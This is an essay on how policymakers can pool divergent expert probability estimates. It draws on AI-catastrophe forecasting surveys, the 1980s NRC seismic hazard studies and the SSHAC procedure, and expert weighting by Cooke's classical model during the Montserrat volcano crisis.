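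Elga argues that denying the equal-weight view leads to an absurd result. Suppose a superforecaster compares fifty of her answers with an AI expert's and concludes that the expert was probably wrong wherever they differ. She would then have a long list of the expert's probable errors without having checked any of the answers.

Elga thinks we can hold the equal-weight view without suspending judgment on most of the interesting questions that smart, well-informed people disagree about. In complicated disputes, people usually disagree about many related questions too, so they have reason not to regard each other as peers. This fits the 2023 groups well. Even setting aside extinction, a sceptic thinks the concerned group is wrong about how fast the world changes and how far to trust theoretical arguments. The equal-weight view doesn't require him to give their estimate as much weight as his own,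 so the groups' failure to converge need not be a sign of bias.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view neglects the evidence the two people started with. If only one of them reasoned well from that evidence, that person has better grounds for keeping their view. Kelly may be right, but his objection doesn't help an official who is consulting experts because she can't tell which of them reasoned well.

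Giving the groups equal weight also doesn't determine which number she should use, since the linear pool's 12.6% and the logarithmic pool's 1.8% both weight them equally. Jehle and Fitelson show in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* that the most obvious ways of stating the view in Bayesian terms are untenable.

### Why an official cannot defer to both groups and average them

The official cannot avoid taking sides by deferring to each group separately, in the sense of the expert principle, and taking a fixed average whenever they differ. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that this is impossible unless the official is certain in advance that the groups will give the same number.

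Suppose each group will report either 1% or 20%, and she plans to take the simple average. Deferring to the sceptics means that if she learns only that they reported 1%, she must believe 1%. Once she also learns the concerned group's report, she will end up at 1% if it was 1%, and at 10.5% if it was 20%. Her probability after hearing only from the sceptics must be a weighted average of these two figures, so it is above 1% if she allows any chance that the concerned group reported 20%. She can therefore defer to the sceptics only if she is certain that the groups won't disagree in this way. The same reasoning with the groups swapped rules out the other way they could disagree.

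The general proof is short. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two groups' forecasts, and let $w$ be the fixed weight on $X$, somewhere between zero and one. If the official averages the forecasts, then after learning only that $X = x$ her probability is $wx + (1-w)\,E[Y \mid X = x]$, where $E$ stands for her expected value. Deferring to the first group means that this must equal $x$, which is possible only if $E[Y \mid X = x] = x$. Each forecast must therefore be an unbiased guide to the other. It follows that $E[XY] = E[X^2] = E[Y^2]$, and so

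$$E[(X-Y)^2] = E[X^2] - 2E[XY] + E[Y^2] = 0.$$

A squared difference is never negative, so its expected value can be zero only if she is certain that the forecasts are equal.

The logarithmic pool doesn't avoid the problem. When the groups differ in the example, it gives 4.8% instead of 10.5%, which is still above 1%. In *How to serve two epistemic masters*, Wroński and Gyenis (2024) extend the result to every rule that returns a number strictly between two different forecasts, provided that only finitely many forecasts are possible. They also show that, under such a rule, nobody can fully defer to a source whose forecasts can go lower or higher than the other's ever do. The official therefore can't fully defer to either group if the sceptics' forecasts can go lower than the concerned group's ever do and the concerned group's can go higher than the sceptics' ever do.

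She can give up one of the requirements. Gallow would give up deferring to each expert individually, though he also considers ranking them so that one overrules the other. Schwarz, in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, a blog post with the same title as the later paper, points out that she can defer to two sources if she combines them flexibly, sometimes following one, sometimes the other and sometimes neither. To do this, she has to know why each source gave its number. Multiplying the odds also works in some cases, because the result can lie outside the range of the two forecasts. For 0.1% and 25%, it gives 0.03%. That would make sense if both groups had started at 50% and then found separate evidence against catastrophe, but they read and discussed much the same material.

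An official who still wants to use a fixed average needs a reason for its weights. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, a paper about climate change, Keith (1996) argues that the share of experts who hold a model is not the probability that the model is right. In the 2023 project, the equal split between sceptics and concerned participants was a recruitment decision. If the institute had recruited 15 sceptics and 7 concerned participants with the same medians, a linear pool weighted by headcount would have been 8.0% instead of 12.6%, with no change in AI itself.

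The official would do better to ask directly how likely the concerned group is to be right. If she treats the risk as 25% under that group's view and 0.1% under the other group's, a precaution that breaks even at a risk of 8% is worth taking when she gives the concerned group at least a 32% chance of being right. For a precaution that breaks even at 1%, a chance of about 4% is enough. She still has to make this judgment herself, but other people can see it and argue with it.

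### What the first results showed

The tournament's short-range questions offer some evidence about which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the groups did on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

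| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. All four results reflect faster progress in language models than most people expected, so they are closer to a single surprise than to four independent ones. A single surprise would favour the experts by a factor of between two and four, rather than the factor of about 65 that four independent results would give.

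The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

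The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Pooling the participants' forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual's, but the median still didn't outperform the trend algorithm.

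Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-range risk estimates, which is the most important finding for the question of catastrophe. Weighting experts by tested accuracy, as scientists did for the Montserrat volcano, would therefore do little to settle the disagreement. The finding also weakens the argument that the concerned group must be wrong because it failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

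### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly since June 2025. In the round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians under two assumptions about how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

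| Assumed state of AI in 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 are close to the 2.13% and 12% that superforecasters and AI experts gave in 2022. The 2023 project suggests that the gap between the two groups doesn't come only from different expectations about the pace of progress, since its sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 and still put the risk far lower. But they weren't asked to assume that such AI would arrive by 2030, so those expectations may still explain part of the gap.

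A median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts in the panel's first three rounds came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, so an official can't use it to estimate the overall risk without knowing how likely rapid progress is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, she would have to consider rapid progress at least 75% likely for the risk by 2100 to reach 8%. The panel also uses a moderate scenario, which complicates the calculation.

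A report on the panel's early rounds originally stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the question asked experts what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

The share of panel members an expert expects to choose the rapid scenario can differ from the probability the expert gives that scenario. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panel member will recognise it, and that otherwise no member will choose the rapid scenario. Another is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the members to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%, although the second gives rapid progress no chance. After readers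 pointed out the problem, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario.

The institute sensibly asked the question this way because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. The drawback, as with reciprocal scoring in the tournament, is that experts forecast other people's opinions. An official who wants the probability of rapid progress will need experts to forecast it directly.

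## Earthquake risk at American nuclear plants: a regulator with two rival expert studies

American nuclear regulators faced a similar split among experts in the 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to know how hard the ground might shake at reactors east of the Rocky Mountains, where large earthquakes are so rare that geologists understand little about their causes. The National Research Council, which later reviewed the resulting guidance, traces the studies to a worry that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, could strike elsewhere in the region.

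Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal laboratory in California, estimated the earthquake hazard for the NRC at all 69 sites in the region with operating reactors. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, produced its own estimates for most of those sites. Both consulted many experts and published their results in 1989. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) calls the two studies landmarks, but reports that their mean hazard estimates differed significantly at most sites.

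A hazard curve gives the estimated annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. Engineers usually choose a small annual probability and design for the level of shaking that corresponds to it on the curve.

Livermore's Jean Savy used the laboratory's 1989 methods and data to calculate a median curve for the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a research site in New Jersey:

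| Peak ground acceleration | Annual probability of stronger shaking | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06g | 0.2% | 500 years |
| 0.08g | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 0.13g | 0.04% | 2,500 years |
| 0.19g | 0.02% | 5,000 years |

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the return period is one divided by the annual probability. When the annual probability falls by a factor of ten, the ground acceleration roughly triples.

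### From expert opinion to a hazard curve

Nobody asked the experts for the hazard curve itself. They gave opinions on its ingredients, and analysts combined these with a standard formula. For each zone where earthquakes start, one needs the yearly number of earthquakes $\nu$, how often they have each magnitude $m$, and how often they occur at each distance $r$ from the site. One also needs a ground-motion model, which gives the probability that an earthquake of that size and distance will shake the site harder than some level $a$. The expected number of such shakings per year is then

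$$\lambda(a) = \sum_{\text{zones}} \nu \iint P(\text{shaking} > a \mid m, r)\, f(m)\, f(r \mid m)\, dr\, dm,$$

where the two $f$ terms describe the spread of magnitudes and distances. When $\lambda(a)$ is small, it is almost equal to the annual probability.

The two studies collected their inputs differently. Livermore interviewed its experts individually. Each ground-motion expert weighted a set of existing models, and Livermore kept discussion among the experts to a minimum to avoid influencing their choices. EPRI grouped its geoscientists into teams to describe the earthquake zones. It left ground motion to a few people at one consulting company, who held workshops, chose three models and set the weights themselves.

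### Similar medians, very different means

The two studies generally agreed on the median hazard. The means at individual sites varied much more, in several cases by a factor of 100 or more, according to *Imperfect science* (1997).

Such a gap is possible because experts' hazard estimates can span several orders of magnitude. DOE's *Risk Engineering Inc Summary Issues* (1992), part of a Department of Energy standard, notes that Livermore's estimates for a given level of shaking came close to a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms followed a bell curve. For a lognormal distribution,

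$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 3, the mean is 1.8 times the median. If it corresponds to a factor of 10, the mean is 14 times the median. Two studies can therefore agree on the median and still have means that differ nearly eightfold, just because one found more uncertainty than the other. DOE found that Livermore had used more ground-motion models than EPRI, with a wider range of opinions behind them.

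Livermore's expert number 5 accounted for much of the upper end of its range. Livermore recognised that the ground-motion model this expert chose could dominate the highest estimates, especially at sites on rock. *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991* describes doubts about how the model used data from the western United States to predict shaking in the east.

One expert's answer can dominate an average. Suppose four experts put the annual probability of some level of shaking at 1 in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the linear pool, which here is the simple average, is about 1 in 4,800, and 96% of it comes from the fifth expert.

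The same working group thought EPRI might have understated the uncertainty about ground motion, which would make its mean unreliable too. Using the median doesn't fully solve the problem, because an official who wants to compare the expected damage with the cost of a stronger building needs the mean. Expected damage depends on the high estimates as well as the middle one.

DOE, which had its own nuclear facilities to protect, adopted an interim solution in place of either study's mean curve. It raised the median by a correction factor and called the result a "pseudo-mean". In DOE's *Part A Comments* (1992), one commenter complains that the latest draft had restored Expert 5's results, which raised the pseudo-mean acceleration by about 25–40%. On the Princeton curve, raising the acceleration by that much reduces the annual probability by a little less than half.

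In the early 1990s, Livermore repeated its ground-motion elicitation, but asked experts to estimate the shaking, and their uncertainty about it, for specific combinations of magnitude and distance instead of giving weights to whole models. Under this format, an expert who likes a model has to look at what it predicts in each case, so a strange prediction is easier to notice. But Livermore again did little more than combine the answers into one distribution, and the experts hardly discussed them with one another, although Livermore had intended them to.

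### A committee on procedure

In early 1993, the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose seven members wrote the 1997 report. Some of those involved wanted the committee to work out why the Livermore and EPRI results differed. It preferred to recommend a better method for future studies and never decided which study was correct.

The committee mainly concluded that hazard studies usually differ because of their procedures, not the earth science. The National Research Council credited the committee with substantial contributions but criticised it for not documenting the lessons of past studies. This criticism matters because the committee's diagnosis rests largely on its members' experience and conversations with people who had worked on the two projects. Nobody reran one study with the other's procedure to see how much closer the results would be.

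The committee thought that many of the problems came from confusion about the experts' role. A proponent argues for a particular hypothesis, as scientists normally do, while an evaluator judges how much weight each credible hypothesis deserves, including her own. The same person can do both at different times, but a panel needs evaluators. For a study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, the organisers wrote down in advance that they might remove a panel member who promoted one model to the exclusion of all others.

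Every study also needs a technical integrator, a person or small team who produces the final distribution and takes intellectual responsibility for it. The committee ruled out studies in which an analyst simply collects other people's inputs and adds them up without owning the result. It defined four levels of study:

| Level | How the integrator learns what experts think | Who evaluates the hypotheses |
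|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the literature | The integrator |
| 2 | Also contacts proponents and people who know particular data | The integrator |
| 3 | Also brings them together to debate | The integrator |
| 4 | Runs a panel through a series of workshops | The panel, whose judgments the integrator combines |

At every level, the integrator tries to represent the range of defensible interpretations that the informed scientific community would hold, and how much support each would have. "Informed" is partly hypothetical, because it describes specialists as if they had all seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions as the panel.

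At level 4, each expert therefore gives her own estimate and uncertainty, then estimates what the whole community's distribution would be. She can sensibly report that her own estimate is lower than most of her colleagues' would be. This resembles reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but the committee used the second answer to correct for an unrepresentative panel, not to score experts.

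Agreement on the second answer is easier to reach. The committee tested its ideas in two workshops on ground motion. Even after long discussion, the experts disagreed about which single model they would use, but when they gave weights to all the models, their weights were very similar. If the example panel worked this way, the 0.1% expert would have to say how much weight an informed colleague should give to the reasoning behind the 40% estimate. He might say one in fifty, which already implies a probability above 0.1%.

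### When equal weights are justified

The committee objected to choosing equal weights before anyone knew whether they suited the panel, but it had nothing against them as an outcome. Equal weights spare the integrator from ranking colleagues, and such a ranking is hard to defend in a regulatory hearing.

According to Budnitz and colleagues, equal weights are appropriate only if the experts are equally credible, their data and models overlap equally, and the panel is an unbiased sample of the field. Discussion can help even out the overlap by showing everyone the same evidence, but it can't guarantee that a panel of five represents a field of a hundred.

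The committee describes an earlier study in which one expert was certain that a whole region could have earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale. On a panel of five, equal weights would give this expert 20% of the total weight. If the expert admits that no one else among a hundred specialists would agree, a weight of 1% represents the field better. In the invented example above, cutting the fifth expert's weight from 20% to 1% lowers the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000, though that expert still accounts for half of the mean.

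The committee replaced automatic equal weighting with a sequence of options. The integrator first looks for agreement on a distribution that represents the community. If there is no agreement, she uses equal weights where the conditions for equal weighting hold and explicit unequal weights where they don't. In rare cases, she can draw a combined distribution from the arguments without assigning fixed weights. The committee advises against reducing the weight of an unusual answer if doing so would hardly change the result.

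Under the committee's definition, an expert is an outlier only if her answer is unusual and the integrator and the other panel members judge that she cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. A lone expert with good evidence should be able to persuade the evaluators to take her hypothesis seriously, which would raise its weight.

The procedure would not justify ignoring the high estimates of AI risk. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%, so a panel of five with one expert at 40% does not over-represent high estimates. An integrator could still think the 40% estimate badly argued, but other evaluators would think the same of the 0.1% estimate.

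Keith's objection that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is right applies even to a perfect sample of the field. The committee aimed to represent the whole scientific community because it thought public policy should rest on that community's state of knowledge, not on the judgment of any one expert or panel. An official who adopts the result is therefore deferring to a field, and she needs some reason to think the field is good at answering the question.

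### How much discretion the integrator has

The committee says that the integrator should not be a "super-expert" with the final say on which interpretations have most merit, but one of its own examples makes this hard to accept in full. Two experts give different distributions for the same quantity because they disagree about whether a piece of evidence applies. The integrator studies their arguments and decides that the evidence is probably irrelevant at low values of the quantity but can't be dismissed at moderate ones. She then draws her own curve, which matches neither expert's distribution nor their average. Her curve may well be the most sensible one, but she had to make a scientific judgment to draw it.

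An outsider would struggle to prove her wrong, because she is estimating what a community would think if it had studied evidence that most of its members haven't. An ordinary survey of those members can't check her answer.

As safeguards, the committee makes the integrator show her curve to the experts, respond to their objections, and publish the original distributions with her reasons. Peer reviewers follow the work from early on, while there is still time to change it, although the committee admits that this makes them somewhat less independent. The integrator still has discretion, but others can see how she used it, and anyone who disagrees with her curve can average the two original distributions instead.

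Mechanical averaging also involves hidden choices. Livermore's mean, for example, depended heavily on the choice to include expert 5. Averaging didn't protect the studies from accusations of manipulation either. In a comment on a proposed siting rule, held by the NRC, a commenter objected that both studies had manipulated expert opinions statistically. The better argument for an integrator is that she puts her name to her choices and explains them in writing.

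### Cost and results

The committee wrote in 1997 that some applications were important enough for sponsors to spend more than a million dollars on a full study. But it thought that most technical questions didn't need a panel, and that a sponsor could use level 3 for the one disputed issue and level 1 for everything else.

The committee's test of its method was whether different groups applying it independently would get results that overlapped within their stated uncertainties. The largest later study of the eastern United States could not show whether two separate teams would agree, because the former rivals did it together. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that EPRI, DOE and the NRC spent four years on a joint model of earthquake zones to replace those in use since the late 1980s. The joint model was still valuable because the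 regulator and the industry no longer had to argue over two sets of zones.

National hazard maps have changed fairly little from one edition to the next. The Congressional Research Service reports that the 2008 maps generally showed shaking 10–15% lower than the 2002 maps across much of the central and eastern United States. This is weak evidence about the committee's method, since the US Geological Survey made both maps, and they are likely to be closer to each other than to a rival's. The percentages also refer to the strength of shaking, so they aren't directly comparable to a hundredfold gap in probability.

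One can also estimate how much a study's mean depends on who happened to take part. *Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America* (McGuire, 2012) does this for past studies with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original one. For the example panel, this means drawing five experts at random, allowing repeats, and averaging their answers each time. These averages have a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points around the original 11.2%. About a third of the draws leave out the expert who answered 40%, and their averages can't exceed 10%. The calculation measures only the variation due to which experts are drawn, so an error that all the experts share would not show up in it.

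The procedure has lasted. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised the guidance for the NRC, and the agency's staff took part in a level 2 study, published in 2021, of how local ground conditions alter shaking. The committee had hoped results would stay stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. DOE facilities must review their hazard assessments at least every ten years, but Idaho National Laboratory notes that none of the governing documents gives step-by-step guidance on deciding when new information requires an update.

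### What the regulator had that AI lacks

Nearly all the earthquake experts accepted the same physical model, though they disagreed about the rates, magnitudes and ground motions to put into it. Analysts could therefore trace a difference in the result to a particular input. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 AI project had no model of the risk that both sides accepted.

DOE's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Draft New Production Reactor Probabilistic Seismic Hazard* (1992) describes a comparison of both studies' ground-motion models with instrument records of shaking in the eastern United States. Records of small and moderate earthquakes provided a check on part of the calculation, though they couldn't settle how often the rarest earthquakes happen. Tests of AI systems measure what the systems can do, but officials have no series of small AI catastrophes from which to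 learn how often such abilities lead to mass deaths.

Engineers can also design a plant from a hazard curve. Once the regulator has chosen an annual probability, the curve gives the acceleration the plant must withstand. If the estimate rises, engineers know how to strengthen the plant to match, for instance by building for 0.19g instead of 0.13g. If the estimated probability of AI catastrophe rises from 5% to 10%, a developer can't work out from that change which safeguard to add or how much protection it would give.

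The NRC could not license a plant without a figure for earthquake ground motion. Its siting rules, as the NRC summarises them, require an adequate evaluation of the Safe Shutdown Earthquake, the ground motion for which the plant's essential safety systems must keep working, and an appropriate analysis of its uncertainty. A reviewer who distrusted both expert studies still had to accept some value or refuse the licence. An official dealing with AI can often require a test, restrict a use or delay a release without first settling on a probability of catastrophe, so she has less reason to adopt a pooled estimate merely because it is the only one available.

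## The Montserrat volcano: weighting experts by tested accuracy

The seismic committee relied on a technical integrator to judge how much weight an unusual expert deserved. Another way is to test the experts and weight them by their scores. Willy Aspinall, a British risk consultant, recommended this to engineers at a workshop on nuclear sites in *Performance-based expert judgement* (2005), as a formal way to deal with Livermore's expert 5. By then he had used the method for almost ten years on Montserrat, a Caribbean island with an erupting volcano.

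### Probabilities for an island

In 1976, the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for several months, but the eruption they feared never came, and the scientists quarrelled in public. Aspinall (2006) writes in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that this led him and Gordon Woo to propose a formal procedure for collecting volcanologists' opinions in a crisis. They chose the classical model, a method from Delft University of Technology that the European Space Agency had used for risk assessment. Its inventor, the mathematician Roger Cooke, says in the interview *Building on Foundations* that he was not involved in the volcano work.

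Montserrat's Soufrière Hills volcano became active in July 1995 after 400 quiet years. The volcano takes up a third of the small island, so officials had few safe places to send people and had to keep deciding where the exclusion zone should end. Scientists disagreed about what would happen next. More than 70 scientists and technicians worked at the observatory over the first decade, and nearly all took part in elicitations, in which they gave probabilities for events such as a large explosion or the collapse of the lava dome.

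On 25 June 1997 a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas and ash, killed at least 19 people who had entered the exclusion zone against official advice. After another elicitation that summer, the observatory called the Salem area unsafe and recommended evacuating all of it. Officials were less sure whether the probabilities showed that the north of the island was safe.

Baxter, Woo and Pomonis (1998), in *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat*, went on to estimate deaths. For each possible event, they combined its probability with the chance that it would reach a given area and the share of people there whom it would kill. They took many of these inputs from the scientists' judgments, as ranges, and ran ten thousand simulations. The results cover the following six months:

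| Where the 4,089 remaining islanders live | At least one death | At least ten deaths |
|---|---|---|
| As in November 1997 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% |
| Nobody inside the exclusion zone | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% |
| Everyone north of Lawyer's Mountain | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% |

Enforcing the existing zone would have cut the chance of any death by a factor of about 26. An official could have acted on that comparison even if she thought all the eruption probabilities were three times too high, because the error would have affected every row. She would still have had to trust the scientists about how far the flows would reach.

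It is hard to say how much the elicitations affected decisions. In a 2005 talk, Aspinall presented them as a source of prompt, traceable decisions on public alert levels. But Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, write that few if any changes to the zone boundaries can be linked to specific advice from the scientific committee, because the authorities never formally told the committee their reasons. Most changes did fit the risk levels the scientists had assessed. People were still living in Salem in January 1998, months after the advice to evacuate. Montserrat had no agreed limit for tolerable volcanic risk and didn't use cost-benefit analysis, so officials had no break-even probability to compare with the estimates.

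In *Structured elicitation at Piton de la Fournaise volcano*, Tadini (2022) calls Montserrat the classic example of successful elicitation in a volcanic crisis. Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the scientists' probability estimates with what happened. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 83% did better than an uninformed baseline forecast. The volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and their review, and they credit updated access restrictions with keeping people away from several later flows. This is good evidence that the forecasts were useful, but it doesn't show that weighting improved them, since an unweighted average might have beaten the same baseline.

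### How the classical model sets the weights

The model is named after classical statistical testing because it treats "this expert is well calibrated" as a hypothesis to test. The analyst begins by asking the experts seed questions. They don't know the answers, but she does or soon will. Aspinall's team wrote its seed questions in a hurry during the first weeks of the crisis. The experts had to estimate, for example, what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide and how much a well-known evacuation had cost.

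For each question, the expert gives three quantiles. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. These quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If she is calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values will fall in them over many questions. Let $p_i$ be these expected shares and $s_i$ the shares observed over $N$ seed questions. The mismatch between them is

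$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i},$$

where an empty interval contributes zero. The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

$$C = P\big(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s,p)\big).$$

Here $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. A perfect match scores 1, and an expert whose ranges often miss the true value scores close to 0.

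An expert could protect her calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score that rewards narrow ones. The analyst sets overall limits for each question, usually slightly wider than needed to contain the true value and every expert's quantiles. If $r_i$ is the share of this overall range that lies in the expert's $i$th interval, her information score on the question is

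$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i},$$

and the analyst averages it over the questions. (For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, she measures the range on a logarithmic scale.)

Finally, the analyst multiplies each expert's two scores. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight, and the others get weights proportional to that product. The pooled estimate is the linear pool with these weights. Cooke writes in *Response to discussants* (2008) that the theory requires some positive cut-off but doesn't determine its value. He usually chooses the cut-off that gives the pool the best score on the seed questions.

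### Two experts and ten questions

Suppose ten seed questions ask for percentages, and the analyst sets the limits at 0 and 100. A cautious expert gives 25, 50 and 75 as her quantiles for every question, and a confident expert gives 40, 50 and 60. The true values are 18, 31, 36, 43, 48, 52, 57, 64, 69 and 73.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
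| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.0021 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 99.2% | 0.8% |

About one value in ten should have fallen outside the confident expert's range, but six did. Her information score is three times as high as the cautious expert's, but her calibration score is about 380 times lower, so the extra information hardly helps her. A cut-off of 0.05 removes her from the pool. If the cautious expert then gives a dangerous eruption a probability of 10% and the confident one gives it 1%, the pooled estimate is 10%, whereas equal weights would give 5.5%.

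Weights this uneven are common. On Montserrat, the highest weight was originally 48,000 times the lowest. Aspinall reduced this ratio to 27 by lowering the power of the calibration test to a third, which means scoring the experts as if they had answered fewer questions. With the same power and no cut-off, the confident expert in the example gets 37% of the weight, and the pooled estimate is 6.7%.

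Aspinall thought the people involved would accept the flatter weights more readily. Cooke comments that keeping a positive weight for every expert isn't really consistent with the theory, but has worked well in practice. Someone therefore has to decide how much the test scores should affect the weights.

### Does weighting beat a simple average?

Experts often do badly on seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. This is a reason to test experts, but it doesn't show that weighting them by their scores on one set of questions improves the answers to another.

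Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether they do, and whether the scoring gives experts an incentive to report honestly on each question. Cooke replied that rewarding individual answers and building an accurate pool are different goals. He imagined two forecasters who each give 1,000 probabilities of rain, 100 at each of ten levels from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second gives less than 50% on every dry day and more than 50% on every wet day. A standard score for individual forecasts favours the second, although he is badly calibrated. The example supports Cooke's distinction but also shows a limit of calibration. Someone who noticed the pattern would much prefer the second forecaster, because he always separates wet days from dry ones.

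To test performance on new questions, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Weighting experts by accuracy beat weighting them equally in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against weighting, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 80%, another gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. If the weights depend on how well each expert predicted the tosses, the two experts get equal weight and the pool gives tails a probability of 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the other's weight, and the pool gives tails only 32% on the removed toss.

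Cooke instead split the questions in half, using one half to set the weights and the other to test them. Weighting won 20 of 26 comparisons. He gives the probability of doing this well by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is 0.0047, and even that assumes the 26 comparisons were independent, when they came in pairs from 13 studies.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports the largest of these tests. It covers 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of a study's questions and tested them on the rest, weighting beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.0007 by chance. The typical advantage was modest. The weighted pool's combined score was 1.44 times the equal-weight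 score on average, compared with 3.36 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. In the worst case, the weighted pool scored less than half as much as the equal-weight pool.

The advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On new questions, the weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equal-weight pools, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. An official worried about rare disasters may not want that trade, because a range that is too narrow can exclude them. Colson and Cooke also excluded the Montserrat elicitations because the same experts took part repeatedly, so the validation doesn't cover the volcano.

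### Could the test work for AI catastrophe?

The AI Impacts surveys, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel report medians or means, not pools weighted by Cooke's scores. His test would not be difficult to run on AI experts, because benchmark results, counts of reported incidents and the share of firms using AI would make seed questions that resolve within a year or so.

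Justifying the weights is harder. Aspinall says the model rests on a fundamental assumption that experts' performance on seed questions predicts their performance on the questions of interest. Colson and Cooke add that analysts rarely observe the answers to the questions of interest, so even the studies above only tested performance on some seed questions against performance on others. The Montserrat volcano at least produced outcomes to check every few months, and these involved the same hazards that threatened the islanders.

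In the tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with long-range risk estimates. This doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over, but it doesn't support weighting experts by tested accuracy either. Such weights could still change the pooled estimate a great deal. If the best scorer on the example panel gets 27 times the weight of each other member, the linear pool is 35.4% when that person is the 40% expert and 1.9% when it is the 0.1% expert. With a ratio of 48,000, the pool would almost equal that person's estimate.

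AI benchmarks would also make the test look stronger than it is, because the calibration score treats seed questions as independent. If an expert underestimates the general pace of progress, the true values on ten benchmarks may all exceed her 95% quantiles. Her calibration score would then be below one in a trillion for what may be a single mistake. Counting the ten results as one question would raise it to about 0.11. The analyst would have to choose an effective number of questions between one and ten, and that choice could determine whether the expert received any weight.

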